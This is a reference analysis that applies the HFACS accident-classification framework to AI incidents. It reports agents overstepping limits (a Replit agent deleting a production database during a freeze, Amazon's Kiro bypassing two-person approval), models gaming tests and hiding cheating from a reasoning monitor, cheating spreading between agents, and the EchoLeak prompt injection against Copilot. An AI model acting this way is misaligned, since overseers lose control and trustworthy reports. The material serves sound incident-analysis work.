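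The analogy is weaker for the mammogram software, which produces a score and no separate plan. A coder can't tell from the score alone whether the software failed to detect the shadow or detected it and classified it as harmless, whereas they could ask a radiologist who had read the scan.

Perceptual errors, which start from poor or misleading sensory input, are the hardest category to apply to AI systems. HFACS separates a pilot's illusion from the response to it because a pilot can learn to distrust the view outside at night and rely on the instruments. The mammogram software has no second source to check unless its developers provide one, so the distinction is of little use there. The software's input may also have been clear, since the tumor was visible on the scan. It failed because the image differed from those in training.

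Even for people, the boundary between perceptual errors and other errors isn't fixed. The Department of Defense's HFACS 8.0 has no separate class for perceptual errors. It puts a misread instrument under performance-based errors and a misjudged distance under judgment and decision-making. An analyst of AI systems therefore loses little by dropping the category and recording which function failed.

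### Parallel lists for human and automated drivers

In *Human Drivers and Automated Vehicles Team Up*, Chajmowicz, van Elslande and colleagues (2024) separate the "functional failure" in a road crash, such as not detecting an obstacle, from the factors that explain it, such as fatigue. They argue that automated drivers will avoid many of the human factors but still fail at the same functions, because both kinds of driver have to perceive, predict and act. They therefore give each kind of driver its own list of failures and its own list of explanations.

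The next table compares some of the entries.

| | Human driver | Automated driver |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Does not monitor the automation | Sensors detect an object partly or not at all |
| Diagnosing | Is unaware of the automation's status | Misjudges the road layout or misidentifies a road user |
| Predicting | Expects the automation to do something it cannot | Reacts poorly to another road user's unexpected maneuver |
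| Explanatory factors | Overconfidence in the automation, distraction | Broken sensor, outdated map, defective training data |

Chajmowicz and colleagues apply the lists to a fatal Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. The car's lane-keeping feature misidentified a worn marking at a highway split as the edge of its lane, steered into the area between the roads and accelerated into a barrier. They code the automated driver's failure as a poor assessment of the road layout and attribute it to the markings and possibly a poor map. In their coding, the human driver failed to monitor the automation because he trusted it too much and was doing a secondary task. He had seven seconds to react but made no effort to avoid the crash.

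The scheme would give the software's failure in Tempe its own category. It would also suit the mammogram case, in which the software misidentified a lesion because of defective training data and the radiologist trusted the software too much.

The researchers also examined California's 2022 reports on test vehicles, which contained fewer than 150 collisions but more than 8,000 disengagements, in which a car left autonomous mode. Hardware and software malfunctions appeared in nearly 25 percent of the disengagements, and poor assessments of other road users or the surroundings in about 20 percent. Each company described its problems in its own way, so these shares depend much on how the researchers interpreted the wording.

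Chajmowicz and colleagues code the human supervisors in this dataset as flawless, but the data could hardly show otherwise, because when a supervisor should have taken over and didn't, there may be no disengagement to report. They also list failures to identify obstacles among the explanatory factors here, although their scheme counts poor identification as a functional failure. The scheme's best feature, its separation of failure from explanation, is therefore hard to maintain in practice.

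The lists also treat rule-breaking differently for the two drivers. A human driver can deliberately trick the automation so they can do something else, but an automated driver can disregard a safety rule only "by mistake".

### Violations and the problem of intent

HFACS violations are willful, so a coder who applied the category to an AI system would have to decide what it means for the system to knowingly break a rule.

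The case for classifying some AI actions as violations starts with incidents in which the rule was explicit, because "error" seems too weak a term for them. Wang and colleagues describe how a coding agent from Replit deleted a business's production database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes. The agent later reported that it had acted "without permission". Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

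Models also exploit the programs that grade their work, which researchers call reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor checked a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. After the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, heavily trained models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it. If a person hid their cheating, that would be good evidence that they knew they were doing something wrong.

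It is weaker evidence in a model. Training that penalizes visible signs of cheating may simply favor outputs without those signs. Vaid cites research showing that written reasoning can omit the actual causes of a model's behavior, which also undermines confessions like the Replit agent's. Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access, so part of the explanation may be that the approval rule didn't technically constrain it.

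Sometimes the intention behind an AI system's unsafe act belongs to someone other than the system. *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* found speeding in 23 percent of the crashes by human drivers that involved planning or deciding factors. It treats speeding as a driver's preference that designers could choose to build into automated cars or leave out. If a car speeds because its designers chose to allow it, the designers committed the violation.

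AgentDoG2, published in November 2026, avoids the issue by basing its 21 failure modes on observable actions, tool calls and outputs, and leaving out "inferred internal motives". An annotator reads the full record of a task and first decides whether it was safe. If it was unsafe, the annotator picks one main label each for the source of the risk, the failure and the harm. The failure label goes to the first substantive violation that the annotator can specify. An attempt that a safeguard blocks before any harm occurs still counts as a failure, for example when an agent tries to copy itself to another machine without permission.

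Several labels cover conduct that HFACS would probably call a violation:

- An agent acts without the required approval.
- It continues working after a visible instruction to stop.
- It tampers with an audit log.
- It claims that a failed action succeeded.

These labels largely replace "the agent knew the rule" with "the rule was visible", which a coder can check. Human reviewers later audited 1,000 labeled records and changed the main failure label in 73. That correction rate is low, but it doesn't measure how often two people would independently choose the same label.

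The scheme still uses some mental language. One label covers agents that behave well under monitoring and postpone violations until nobody is watching, and an annotator needs a stated strategy or comparable actions as evidence. Some of the labels for sources of risk, such as an agent misunderstanding which rule took priority, depend on visible reasoning. The scheme therefore still considers why an agent broke a rule, but separately from whether it did.

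Separating them seems right for coding incidents. Intent matters more when people imagine future incidents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses a method for finding hazards before an accident, and in one of its scenarios an agent develops a separate goal of increasing its own learning. A safety team can plan for that possibility without proving it, but a coder who attributes such a goal to an agent after a real incident needs evidence and usually has only the logs.

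### Cheating that spreads between agents

Researchers can, though, run software through the same situation many times and change one line, which no accident investigator can do with a pilot. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Each agent was a separate session of an AI model, except that a session with several rounds counted once per round.

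The agents received programming problems in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed it. All of them had instructions not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to write "ABORT" and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams of 4 and 16 could read a record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round, each labeled accepted or rejected by an automatic check. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced the higher rate mostly to one added sentence stating that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted.

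| What Vaid changed or compared | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence about acceptance, with no earlier work to see | 4 of 68 | 30 of 68 |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record, compared with only honest work | 4% | 94% |
| A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem in the same conversation | 32% | 70% |
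| The same, but a fresh agent takes over with only written notes | 32% | 39% |
| A cheating neighbor in a network of 256 agents, with no labels | 2% | 44% |

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Other OpenAI models followed the same pattern, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

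Vaid attributes the spread partly to social norms, arguing that people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. This is close to a routine violation in HFACS, a habitual and tolerated breach, although the comparison is this reference's own.

The strongest similarity to human violations at work is the effect of approval. Agents copied an identical cheat much more often when the record labeled it accepted. When an honest teammate warned them, 82 percent still cheated if the cheat was labeled accepted, compared with 20 percent if it had no label. This resembles a workplace where one colleague objects to a shortcut that management has let pass.

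Habit is a poorer match. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again within the same conversation, but the difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with notes. Any habit depended on the text the agent could see, whereas a pilot carries a bad habit to the next flight.

Tolerance can't explain all the cheating either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. In the networks, agents cheated without any labels. Vaid's other explanation is that the record supplies a method. Honest code could never pass the faulty test, and a teammate's cheat showed how to pass it.

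It is also doubtful that the breach was willful. Every agent's instructions included the rule, and an honest option was available, which is about as clear as observable evidence of willfulness can get. But some agents wrote that earlier acceptance suggested the approach was allowed. Vaid also trained a probe on the internal activity of a small open model to detect a statement that cheating was permitted. On a scale where 0 was working alone and 1 was being told that cheating was permitted, seeing a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49 and seeing an unlabeled cheat scored 0.35, with overlapping margins of error. If the model processed the label as permission, the act looks more like a decision error about which instruction took priority than like defiance.

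"Routine violation" therefore describes the agents only loosely, but the label would still lead an investigator to look for whoever tolerated the breach, in this case the people who allowed work to be accepted on the basis of a faulty test. Vaid recommends changing this by labeling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

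## Preconditions: training, prompts, tools and information

The HFACS preconditions for an unsafe act, such as fatigue and bad weather, describe pilots and their surroundings, so a learned system needs a different list. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, 2025) probably has the most developed one so far. It cites HFACS as an example of how aviation classifies causes and adopts the idea behind it that an incident comes from a chain of causes.

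### Three groups of causes

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents with AI agents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors arise from the other two and are the closest to the harm. An appendix to their paper lists 17 specific system factors, 12 contextual factors and 17 cognitive errors. The next table summarizes the system and contextual factors.

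| Group | Kind of factor | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training and feedback data | The data are false, poisoned or incomplete, or raters reward agreeable answers over correct ones |
| | Learning methods | Training makes a model forget something crucial, memorize private data or pursue the wrong goal |
| | System prompt | The developer's standing instructions are vague or encourage bad behavior |
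| | Scaffolding | The code around the model fails to filter out a malicious input |
| Contextual | Task definition | The instructions are vague or contradictory, or the agent has too little time or computing power |
| | Tools | A tool is unavailable, faulty, insecure or more powerful than the task requires |
| | Information | What the agent needs is missing, outdated or false, or contains an attacker's instructions |

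System factors come from how developers built the agent and stay the same from one use to the next, so one flaw can cause a class of incidents. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Similarly, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Feedback can also push a model too far in a direction developers wanted. If raters reward a model for refusing malicious requests, it may start to refuse harmless ones.

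Contextual factors depend on where and how someone uses the agent. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that looks up people's past orders before giving advice. The order system limits how often the agent can query it. When the agent reaches that limit, it gives generic advice, even though the agent itself has not changed.

For cognitive errors, the paper draws on cognitive science to divide an agent's work into four functions, which the agent performs in order for each task. Its example is a coding assistant that has to add Stripe payments to a web application. The last column below is this report's own comparison with HFACS.

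| Function | How the assistant could fail | Nearest HFACS category |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | It overlooks an existing endpoint, a place where the application receives requests, and plans a duplicate | Skill-based error |
| Understanding | It misunderstands what a subscription involves, so it doesn't realize that it must write code for recurring charges | Decision error |
| Decision-making | It builds its own form for card details, although Stripe's ready-made one carries less security risk | Decision error |
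| Action execution | It leaves out error handling when it writes the code | Skill-based error |

Ezell and colleagues define a cognitive error as an observable flaw in what an agent does, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person. The definition covers tasks done badly and tasks the agent should not have done, such as manipulating a user into buying a product when the user wanted help choosing one.

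HFACS doesn't separate understanding from decision-making as clearly, but some evidence suggests the distinction is useful. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) examines cases in which an AI system got every relevant fact right and still chose the wrong action. Fourteen fast-answering systems produced 53,382 of these errors, and 56 percent occurred in situations where at least half of the systems failed in the same way, compared with about 16 percent if the errors had been spread at random. In 141 situations, all 14 systems made this error. GPT-6.1, which deliberates before it answers, chose correctly in 40 percent of those situations, compared with 88 percent overall.

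This suggests that better information would not prevent every bad decision an agent makes. It also suggests that a coder should record the situation along with the error, because certain situations mislead very different systems.

### Where the groups fall in HFACS

Ezell and colleagues don't map their groups onto the HFACS levels. The mapping below is this reference's own.

| HFACS level | Nearest group in the framework |
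|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Cognitive errors |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Contextual factors and most system factors |
| Unsafe supervision | No group |
| Organizational influences | No group |

System factors are the hardest to classify. If a pilot lacks a skill, HFACS codes the missing skill as a limitation, which is a precondition, and the missing training as inadequate supervision. The framework, by contrast, has a single entry for "content gaps in training", which covers what the model lacks but not how the gap arose. In the invented mammogram case, a coder could record that the training data contained almost no images from the new type of scanner, but would have no place to record that the manufacturer knew about the gap or that the hospital installed the scanner without testing the software on it.

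The omission is a little surprising, because Ezell and colleagues describe human-factors methods as tracing causes from organizational practices down to individual error. Their own causal chain starts one step later, with design choices. An investigator can still ask who made a design choice and why, but unlike HFACS, their framework doesn't prompt that question.

Two later works fill this gap in similar ways. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring businesses against harm from AI agents, recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured incident report before they settle a major claim. The report would cover all three groups, which the plan calls "the right level of granularity". The plan also recommends a separate analysis of organizational decisions, such as whether a company ignored warnings from testing or used an agent for something it wasn't designed to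 do. It describes this analysis as no less important than the technical one and cites aviation as the model.

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask organizations to preserve technical records, including what users and agents did, as well as records of oversight structures, documented safeguards, and the paths staff use to approve or escalate decisions. Without the organizational records, an investigator would have little evidence for coding the upper HFACS levels.

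### EchoLeak

The framework's worked example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to users' email. Researchers found that an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data, even if the user never clicked on anything. This is a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system will read. The researchers reported the vulnerability, and Microsoft fixed it.

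*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) codes EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability rather than as realized harm, because nobody documented harm to a customer. That makes it a near miss under the definition of an AI incident used here. Ezell and colleagues intend their framework to cover near misses too.

They used public information to assign at least one factor in each group, but every assignment left an important question open.

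| Group | What public information showed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | The scaffolding neither filtered out the malicious input nor caught the harmful output | How Microsoft had designed these defenses and what their limits were |
| Contextual factors | An attacker could place instructions in an inbox that Copilot could read | Which kinds of email would trigger the failure |
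| Cognitive errors | Copilot followed the hidden instructions | Whether it mistook them for the user's request or recognized them and complied anyway |

The answer to the last question affects the remedy. If Copilot could not tell the attacker's text from the user's, developers would need to separate or label the two more clearly. If it could tell them apart and complied anyway, clearer labels would not help much, and training it to give outside text less authority would be more promising. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the email, Copilot's intermediate prompts and outputs, its reasoning, and documents on the defenses before and after the fix.

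The case study omits excessive access, a factor that public information could support. Ezell and colleagues cite EchoLeak elsewhere as an example of what an attacker can gain when an agent has more access than it needs, but the appendix omits this factor too. A coder who used the appendix as a checklist might therefore never consider reducing the agent's access, which can limit the damage even when every filter fails.

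An HFACS coder would also ask who approved an assistant that handled untrusted email and confidential data together, and what testing they required. The EchoLeak case study doesn't cover either point. There may have been no failure at that level, since a company can make a reasonable decision and still miss a new kind of attack.

### Which records reveal which causes

Ezell and colleagues also list 18 kinds of records and mark which groups of causes each can help identify. The next table condenses their list.

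| Records | Causes they can reveal |
|---|---|
| System prompts and logs from parts of the scaffolding | System |
| System documentation, change logs and artifacts such as scaffolding code | System |
| User prompts and outside information, such as web pages the agent read | Contextual |
| Seven kinds of information about tools, including their version, permissions, state and errors | Contextual |
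| The model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, and details such as timestamps | All three |
| Exact settings and access to the model, mainly for re-creating the incident | All three |

Change logs can show whether a fault appeared after an update. Tool records can show that a website blocked the agent or that the agent's login had expired.

Cognitive errors have the least evidence. Only five of the 18 kinds of records bear on them, and two of those are mainly useful for re-creating the incident. The other three are the agent's actions, the timestamps and the agent's written reasoning, which can omit the real cause of its behavior. The best test for a cognitive error may therefore be to re-create the incident, changing one input at a time.

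The list is also too strict if an analyst reads it row by row. It marks user prompts and outside information as evidence of contextual factors only, but an investigator needs both the input and the agent's response to it to establish an observation error. For example, to show that the coding assistant overlooked an existing endpoint, the investigator has to know that the endpoint was in the code the assistant read.

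Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers publish the exact version of the model and system, basic facts about the tools, and redacted logs in an incident report, and keep the complete logs and more sensitive documents for investigators who ask for them. How long they should keep them is a hard question. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues propose longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that help people with financial decisions.

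Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what reports on attacks against AI agents should contain. They note that EU law requires some logs to be kept for at least six months, but that an attacker who compromises an agent gradually might go unnoticed for longer.

They also criticize the framework for focusing on incidents unrelated to security. This is overstated, since EchoLeak is a security case and prompt injection appears several times in the framework's lists. But they suggest three additions that would help with ordinary failures too:

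- **What the agent reads from and writes to its memory.** An attacker may plant a false entry in one session that affects the agent in another. The log of the later session might show the entry but not where it came from.
- **Who delegated the task, and with whose permissions.** This would have mattered in the case of Amazon's Kiro agent, which had inherited an engineer's elevated access.
- **Which agents took part and what they told each other.** Each agent may work as expected while the combination fails.

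Pustozerova and colleagues also want reports to separate the autonomy that designers allowed an agent from the autonomy it exercised in the incident. For example, a company's policy might require human approval for risky actions, but the agent might act without it.

Investigators who rely on public sources have much less information than either list requires. Kumar and colleagues could not determine tool access for any of the 487 agent-related events in their registry.

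### HFACS preconditions tested one by one

The framework can be used to test the original HFACS preconditions by putting a learned system in the pilot's place. Some of the seven categories carry over well, and others have no equivalent. The ratings are original to this reference.

| HFACS precondition | Counterpart for a learned system | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Technological environment | Tools that fail, hide errors or refuse access | Close |
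| Crew resource management | Vague or conflicting instructions, and poor communication between agents | Close |
| Physical or mental limitation | Gaps in training, limited memory, too little time or computing power | Close |
| Physical environment | Weather and lighting for cars and robots, but nothing similar for most software agents | Partial |
| Adverse mental state | Distracting text or urgent wording in the input | Partial |
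| Adverse physiological state | None | None |
| Personal readiness | None | None |

The technological environment carries over best to AI incidents, although the agent is now the one acting and its tools are its surroundings. A coding agent that can't see all of a program's error messages is in much the same position as a pilot with a broken gauge.

Communication also applies to AI agents, but a pilot who gets conflicting orders usually knows who gave each one, whereas an agent may receive the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as parts of one long input. Researchers have proposed training models to rank these sources, so that a developer's instruction outranks a user's. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a car dealership's sales agent that helps a user research an unrelated question. Someone classifying this case could treat it as a conflict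 between two instructions or as a failure to rank them.

The HFACS category of physical or mental limitations also matches well, but the framework spreads these limitations across all three of its groups. A gap in training is a system factor, a limit on time or text is a contextual factor, and inadequate memory capacity is a cognitive error. HFACS seems better here, at least for memory, because limited capacity is a condition that leads to errors, not an error itself.

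The category of adverse mental states is harder to apply to agents. Agents don't get tired. When one performs worse late in a long session, the more likely explanation is that it has too much text to process, which is a limitation rather than an adverse mental state. Pressure fits the category better. In a case study in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), repeated obstacles left an agent with no permitted way to finish its task. When the prompts conveyed urgency, the agent began to treat a firm safety rule as a negotiable guideline and eventually broke it. In the same situation without urgent wording, it refused to continue.

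The study interprets the difference as a "motivated cognitive shift". The comparison suggests that the agent was capable of following the rule, but a motive isn't needed to explain the difference. A coder can read the urgent wording in the prompt, record it under task definition, and leave open whether the agent was in anything like a mental state. This is easier than coding stress in people, which an investigator usually has to infer.

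Illness, intoxication and lack of oxygen have no useful equivalent in AI agents. Poisoned training data differs from intoxication because its effects last until developers change the model, rather than wearing off. Personal readiness has no equivalent either, because an agent has no off-duty conduct. If a company deploys an agent before it is ready, the failure is the company's and belongs at a higher level of HFACS.

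Several causes in the framework are new. HFACS treats training mainly as something a supervisor should have provided, but training a learned system can also create the fault, as when raters' preference for agreeable answers teaches a model to flatter. Prompt injection is also new, because HFACS has no precondition for outsiders who deliberately plant false instructions. System prompts are less new because they resemble an airline's written procedures, which HFACS codes at the organizational level.

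Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, provide some evidence that conditions specific to agents are common. They sorted 385 real faults in agent software into 34 types and attribute the differences from traditional software to agents' need to integrate a language model, keep track of their state over many steps and use outside tools. The study covers software faults rather than incidents, so it doesn't show how often such conditions lead to harm. But it suggests that an analyst using only the seven original categories would have trouble describing many of the things that go wrong.

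### When a cause fits two groups

Ezell and colleagues concede that the line between system and contextual factors can blur. Their example is an agent's reward function, the formula that scores its behavior during training. It is part of the system, but it also encodes the goal of a task. If the formula rewards the wrong thing, developers could redesign it or change how they communicate the goal. Ezell and colleagues say a coder should choose whichever category best helps find a remedy, or use both.

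This is sensible advice for investigating one incident, because the two labels may help different people find remedies. After a prompt injection, a developer can improve the filters while a customer blocks access to untrusted websites.

Like the Defense Department's advice on contentious codes, it works less well for counting causes. A prompt injection could count as ineffective scaffolding, an insecure information environment or, if the attacker hid the instructions in a tool's description, a vulnerable tool. The framework also classifies an agent's inability to see error messages as a scaffolding problem in one passage and a tool problem in another. Two teams that agree on every fact will get different totals if one prefers system factors and the other prefers contextual ones.

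Allowing several labels per incident reduces this problem. Kumar and colleagues did this when they classified 451 records of agent-related events using an industry list of ten security risks. They assigned 964 labels, and 350 of the records got more than one. They warn against using the totals to judge how common each risk is, partly because the categories overlap.

Coders could instead classify a factor by who can change it. A customer cannot change the dealership's system prompt, so for the customer it is a system factor. For the company that trained the model, the prompt is part of the context, because another business wrote it. Coders could keep both views by recording the responsible party next to each factor, which would also give them a starting point for the missing questions about supervision.

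Insurance coverage could depend on whether a failure came from the underlying AI model or from the software a customer built around it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* discusses policies that exclude losses caused by the model, because a flaw in one widely used model could lead to claims from many customers at once. To apply the exclusion, an insurer has to tell the two kinds of failure apart, perhaps by running the same prompts on the model alone. The framework counts both as system factors, so a report that recorded only that category would not show whether the policy covered the loss.

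## Unsafe supervision: who oversees an AI system

The framework from Ezell and colleagues has no group for supervision, so an investigator who wants to know who should have prevented an AI system's mistake has to use HFACS instead. To use any of its four categories of unsafe supervision, a coder has to know who the supervisor was. One yes-or-no question in *DoD HFACS7.0*, the Department of Defense's guide to the previous military version, is whether a supervisor violated "a commonly known law or regulation". The supervisor in a squadron is a particular officer, but an AI system's supervisor could be the person watching it, the team that approved its release, or another program that checks its outputs.

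### Who can fill the supervisor's role

At a hypothetical company, delivery robots drive themselves along sidewalks. A remote operator watches several robots on video and can stop any of them. A release team decides when to install new software on the robots. A monitoring program checks each planned path and is meant to halt a robot before it enters the road.

| HFACS category | Remote operator | Release team | Monitoring program |
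|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate supervision | Looks away and misses a robot heading into traffic | Doesn't test the software on icy sidewalks | Fails to flag a dangerous path |
| Planned inappropriate operations | None, unless the operator chooses the routes | Sends robots to steep streets where nobody has tested them | None |
| Failure to correct a known problem | Sees a robot brake late all week and doesn't report it | Leaves a known braking fault in the new version | Flags the fault, but nobody acts on the alert |
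| Supervisory violation | Switches off the monitoring program against company rules | Skips a required test | None |

The release team matches the HFACS supervisor best, because it can fail in all four ways. The operator has much less authority. An operator who can only stop a robot can't retrain it, reroute it or take it out of service, which are most of a supervisor's duties in HFACS.

The monitoring program can't plan a bad operation or knowingly break a rule. If it misses a dangerous path, its error is much like the driving software's, and a coder can record both the same way. If it raises an alert and nobody responds, the failure belongs to the people who received it.

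A monitor can also judge correctly and still not prevent the harm. For example, some of Vaid's programming agents cheated after seeing cheats that an AI reviewer had rejected. If this happened in a company, the person classifying the incident would need to find out who had left rejected work where other agents could copy it.

The Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) Handbook*, the current military version, calls this level "Supervisory / Leader Influences". That name is broader, but a leader is still a person in charge of other people, which leaves unclear who counts as an AI system's supervisor.

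### How one lapse changes the totals

Suppose a robot rolls into the street while its operator is looking at another screen. A coder who regards the operator as the driver will record the lapse as an unsafe act and the software's mistake as part of the technological environment. If the coder instead regards the software as the driver, its mistake becomes the unsafe act and the operator's lapse becomes inadequate supervision. Coders face the same choice about the operator in the Tempe crash.

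Suppose the company has 50 such incidents. Each involves one software mistake and one operator's lapse, and in ten of them a manager had also given the operator too many robots to watch. The table shows the totals for both approaches and for a third, in which the coder records the software's mistake and the operator's lapse as separate acts.

| Level | Operator as driver | Operator as supervisor | Two separate acts |
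|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | 50 (operators) | 50 (software) | 100 (both) |
| Preconditions | 50 (software) | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe supervision | 10 (managers) | 60 (50 operators, 10 managers) | 10 (managers) |
| Supervision's share of all causes | 9% | 55% | 9% |

Every column covers the same incidents. Someone who saw only the middle column might conclude that the company is badly managed, although managers contributed to just ten incidents. The first two columns also have the same number of unsafe acts, but one counts people's lapses and the other counts software mistakes. Two databases could therefore report the same totals while counting entirely different things.

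Reason's distinction between active failures and latent conditions favors the third approach, which reserves the supervision level for people who can change the system, its tasks or its staffing. In Reason's terms, the operator's lapse is an active failure, whatever the operator's job title, and the manager's staffing decision is a latent condition. The drawback is that the totals no longer show whether a person was doing the work or watching a machine do it, so coders would need to note that next to each act.

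A rule based on the person's role would be harder to apply, because the role can change within minutes. The International Maritime Organization distinguishes four degrees of autonomy for ships. In the third, someone on shore controls a ship with no crew aboard, and in the fourth, the ship's operating system makes the decisions. A ship might switch between these degrees during a voyage. If the person on shore missed the same obstacle just before and just after a switch, a role-based rule would classify the lapse in the third degree as an unsafe act and the lapse in the fourth as unsafe supervision.

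### A survey of experts on remotely controlled ships

Researchers have little accident data on remotely controlled merchant ships because only a few prototypes are in operation. Wróbel, Gil and Chae (2021), in *On the Influence of Human Factors on Safety of Remotely-Controlled Merchant Vessels*, therefore asked experts which human factors would matter most. They used HFACS-MA, a maritime version of HFACS with 21 categories and a fifth level at the top for external factors, such as gaps in legislation. Because people control these ships remotely, the person on shore is clearly the operator, and "supervision" refers to that person's managers.

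In September 2020, Wróbel and colleagues sent an online questionnaire to people who had worked on autonomous shipping, and 32 completed it. Nineteen were from South Korea, six from Poland, two from Germany and five from other countries. Each respondent moved 75 sliders, one for every link between a category and another on the next level down. With one slider, for example, they rated how much a failure to correct known problems would affect the operator's condition. The sliders had descriptions at the middle and the two ends but no numbers, so that respondents wouldn't choose round numbers. The researchers converted the positions to a scale from 0 to 100 and removed 16 outliers from the 2,400 answers.

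The next table gives Wróbel and colleagues' median scores for the influence of supervision on four of the six preconditions. The last column, which they don't report, is a simple average of all six medians.

| Supervision category | Operator's condition | Equipment | Procedures and software | Communication between people | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to correct a known problem | 49 | 51.5 | 42.5 | 44 | 43.5 |
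| Supervisory violations | 50 | 32 | 34.5 | 45.5 | 38.2 |
| Inadequate supervision | 35.5 | 35 | 33.5 | 45 | 35.6 |
| Planned inappropriate operations | 29 | 27 | 27.5 | 18 | 23.2 |

Wróbel and colleagues conclude that the categories that matter most for safety are failure to correct a known problem and the operator's condition. The operator's condition received the highest score in the survey, 57, for its influence on mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Planned inappropriate operations scored low, perhaps because the experts expected operators to make up for bad planning during the voyage.

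The lead for known problems is modest and comes mostly from the scores for equipment and the ship's surroundings, such as harbors and traffic control. For the operator's condition, supervisory violations scored one point higher. The experts also disagreed a lot, with standard deviations of 19 to 30 points for the supervision scores. Wróbel and colleagues ignored the direction of each answer, so an expert who thought one factor would reduce another counted the same as one who thought it would increase it.

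The paper also concludes that the experts gave more weight to active failures than to latent ones, and saw the operator as the last and most important barrier. The scores only partly support this. The links from the organization to supervision had the highest overall median (40), above the links from preconditions to unsafe acts (36).

The scores also measure how much a factor would matter if it occurred, not how often it occurs. A later survey, *A human factor analysis of remote-control failure for maritime autonomous surface ships* (Li and Yuen, 2024), organized 31 factors under HFACS and found that experts considered adverse mental and cognitive states, rather than supervision, the most threatening. The two surveys therefore agree that the operator's condition matters, but only Wróbel and colleagues' survey gives special importance to correcting known problems.

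### What drone mishaps add

Drones have a longer record of accidents than remotely controlled ships, and researchers have used HFACS to code several sets of drone accidents. They identified supervision problems in anywhere from none to at least half of the reports, depending on the set.

*Identifying Human Factor Causes of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Safety Occurrences* (2025) covers 290 reports on Australian civil drones from 2008 to 2019. A single researcher judged that human factors were a leading cause in 100 of them, and coded 75 as unsafe acts, 25 as preconditions and none as unsafe supervision. Pilots often misjudged distance. Perceptual errors made up 22 of the 75 unsafe acts, or 29 percent, compared with about 6 percent for powered aircraft in general. A pilot on the ground has trouble seeing how close a drone is to a tree, and people who oversee other machines by video may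 have similar difficulties.

The study suggests that it found no supervisory failures because many civil drone businesses are small and the owner is also the pilot, so the pilot has no supervisor. This is plausible, but the method could also explain the result. Pilots wrote 96.6 percent of the reports themselves, and a pilot reporting a collision with a tree may not describe how the company plans its flights. The percentages for the codes also add up to exactly 100, so each report apparently received only one code. A supervisor's failure would then have been recorded only if the coder judged it more important than anything the pilot did.

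*UAV Accident Forensics via HFACS-LLM Reasoning* (2025), which studies whether language models can do HFACS coding, has a very different result. In one passage, it lists ineffective supervision among the categories that appear in at least half of its 200 reports on US drones, taken from NASA's voluntary reporting system. The reports were coded with HFACS version 8.0 and had an average of 7.6 factors each. Version 8.0 counts a failure to correct a known hazard as ineffective supervision, so this category is broader than its counterpart in the 19-category edition.

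That figure is probably too high for drone mishaps in general, because the researchers chose the 200 reports partly for their clear narratives and partly to cover every HFACS category. Another passage in the study omits ineffective supervision from its list of the most common categories. The study also gives two accounts of how the reference labels were made. In one, five experts coded each report independently. In the other, experts checked labels proposed by a language model, which could have led them to accept supervision failures they wouldn't have looked for themselves.

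In one of the reports, a pilot let an unqualified person take the pilot's seat during a mission. The study treats this partly as a failure of supervision, but a coder who regarded the pilot as a member of the crew could have recorded it as an operator's violation at the lowest level, unsafe acts. The study also cites an HFACS review of 221 US military drone mishaps, 60 percent of which involved at least one unsafe act by "a remote pilot or supervisor". That figure combines the two roles, so it doesn't show how many of the failures were supervisory.

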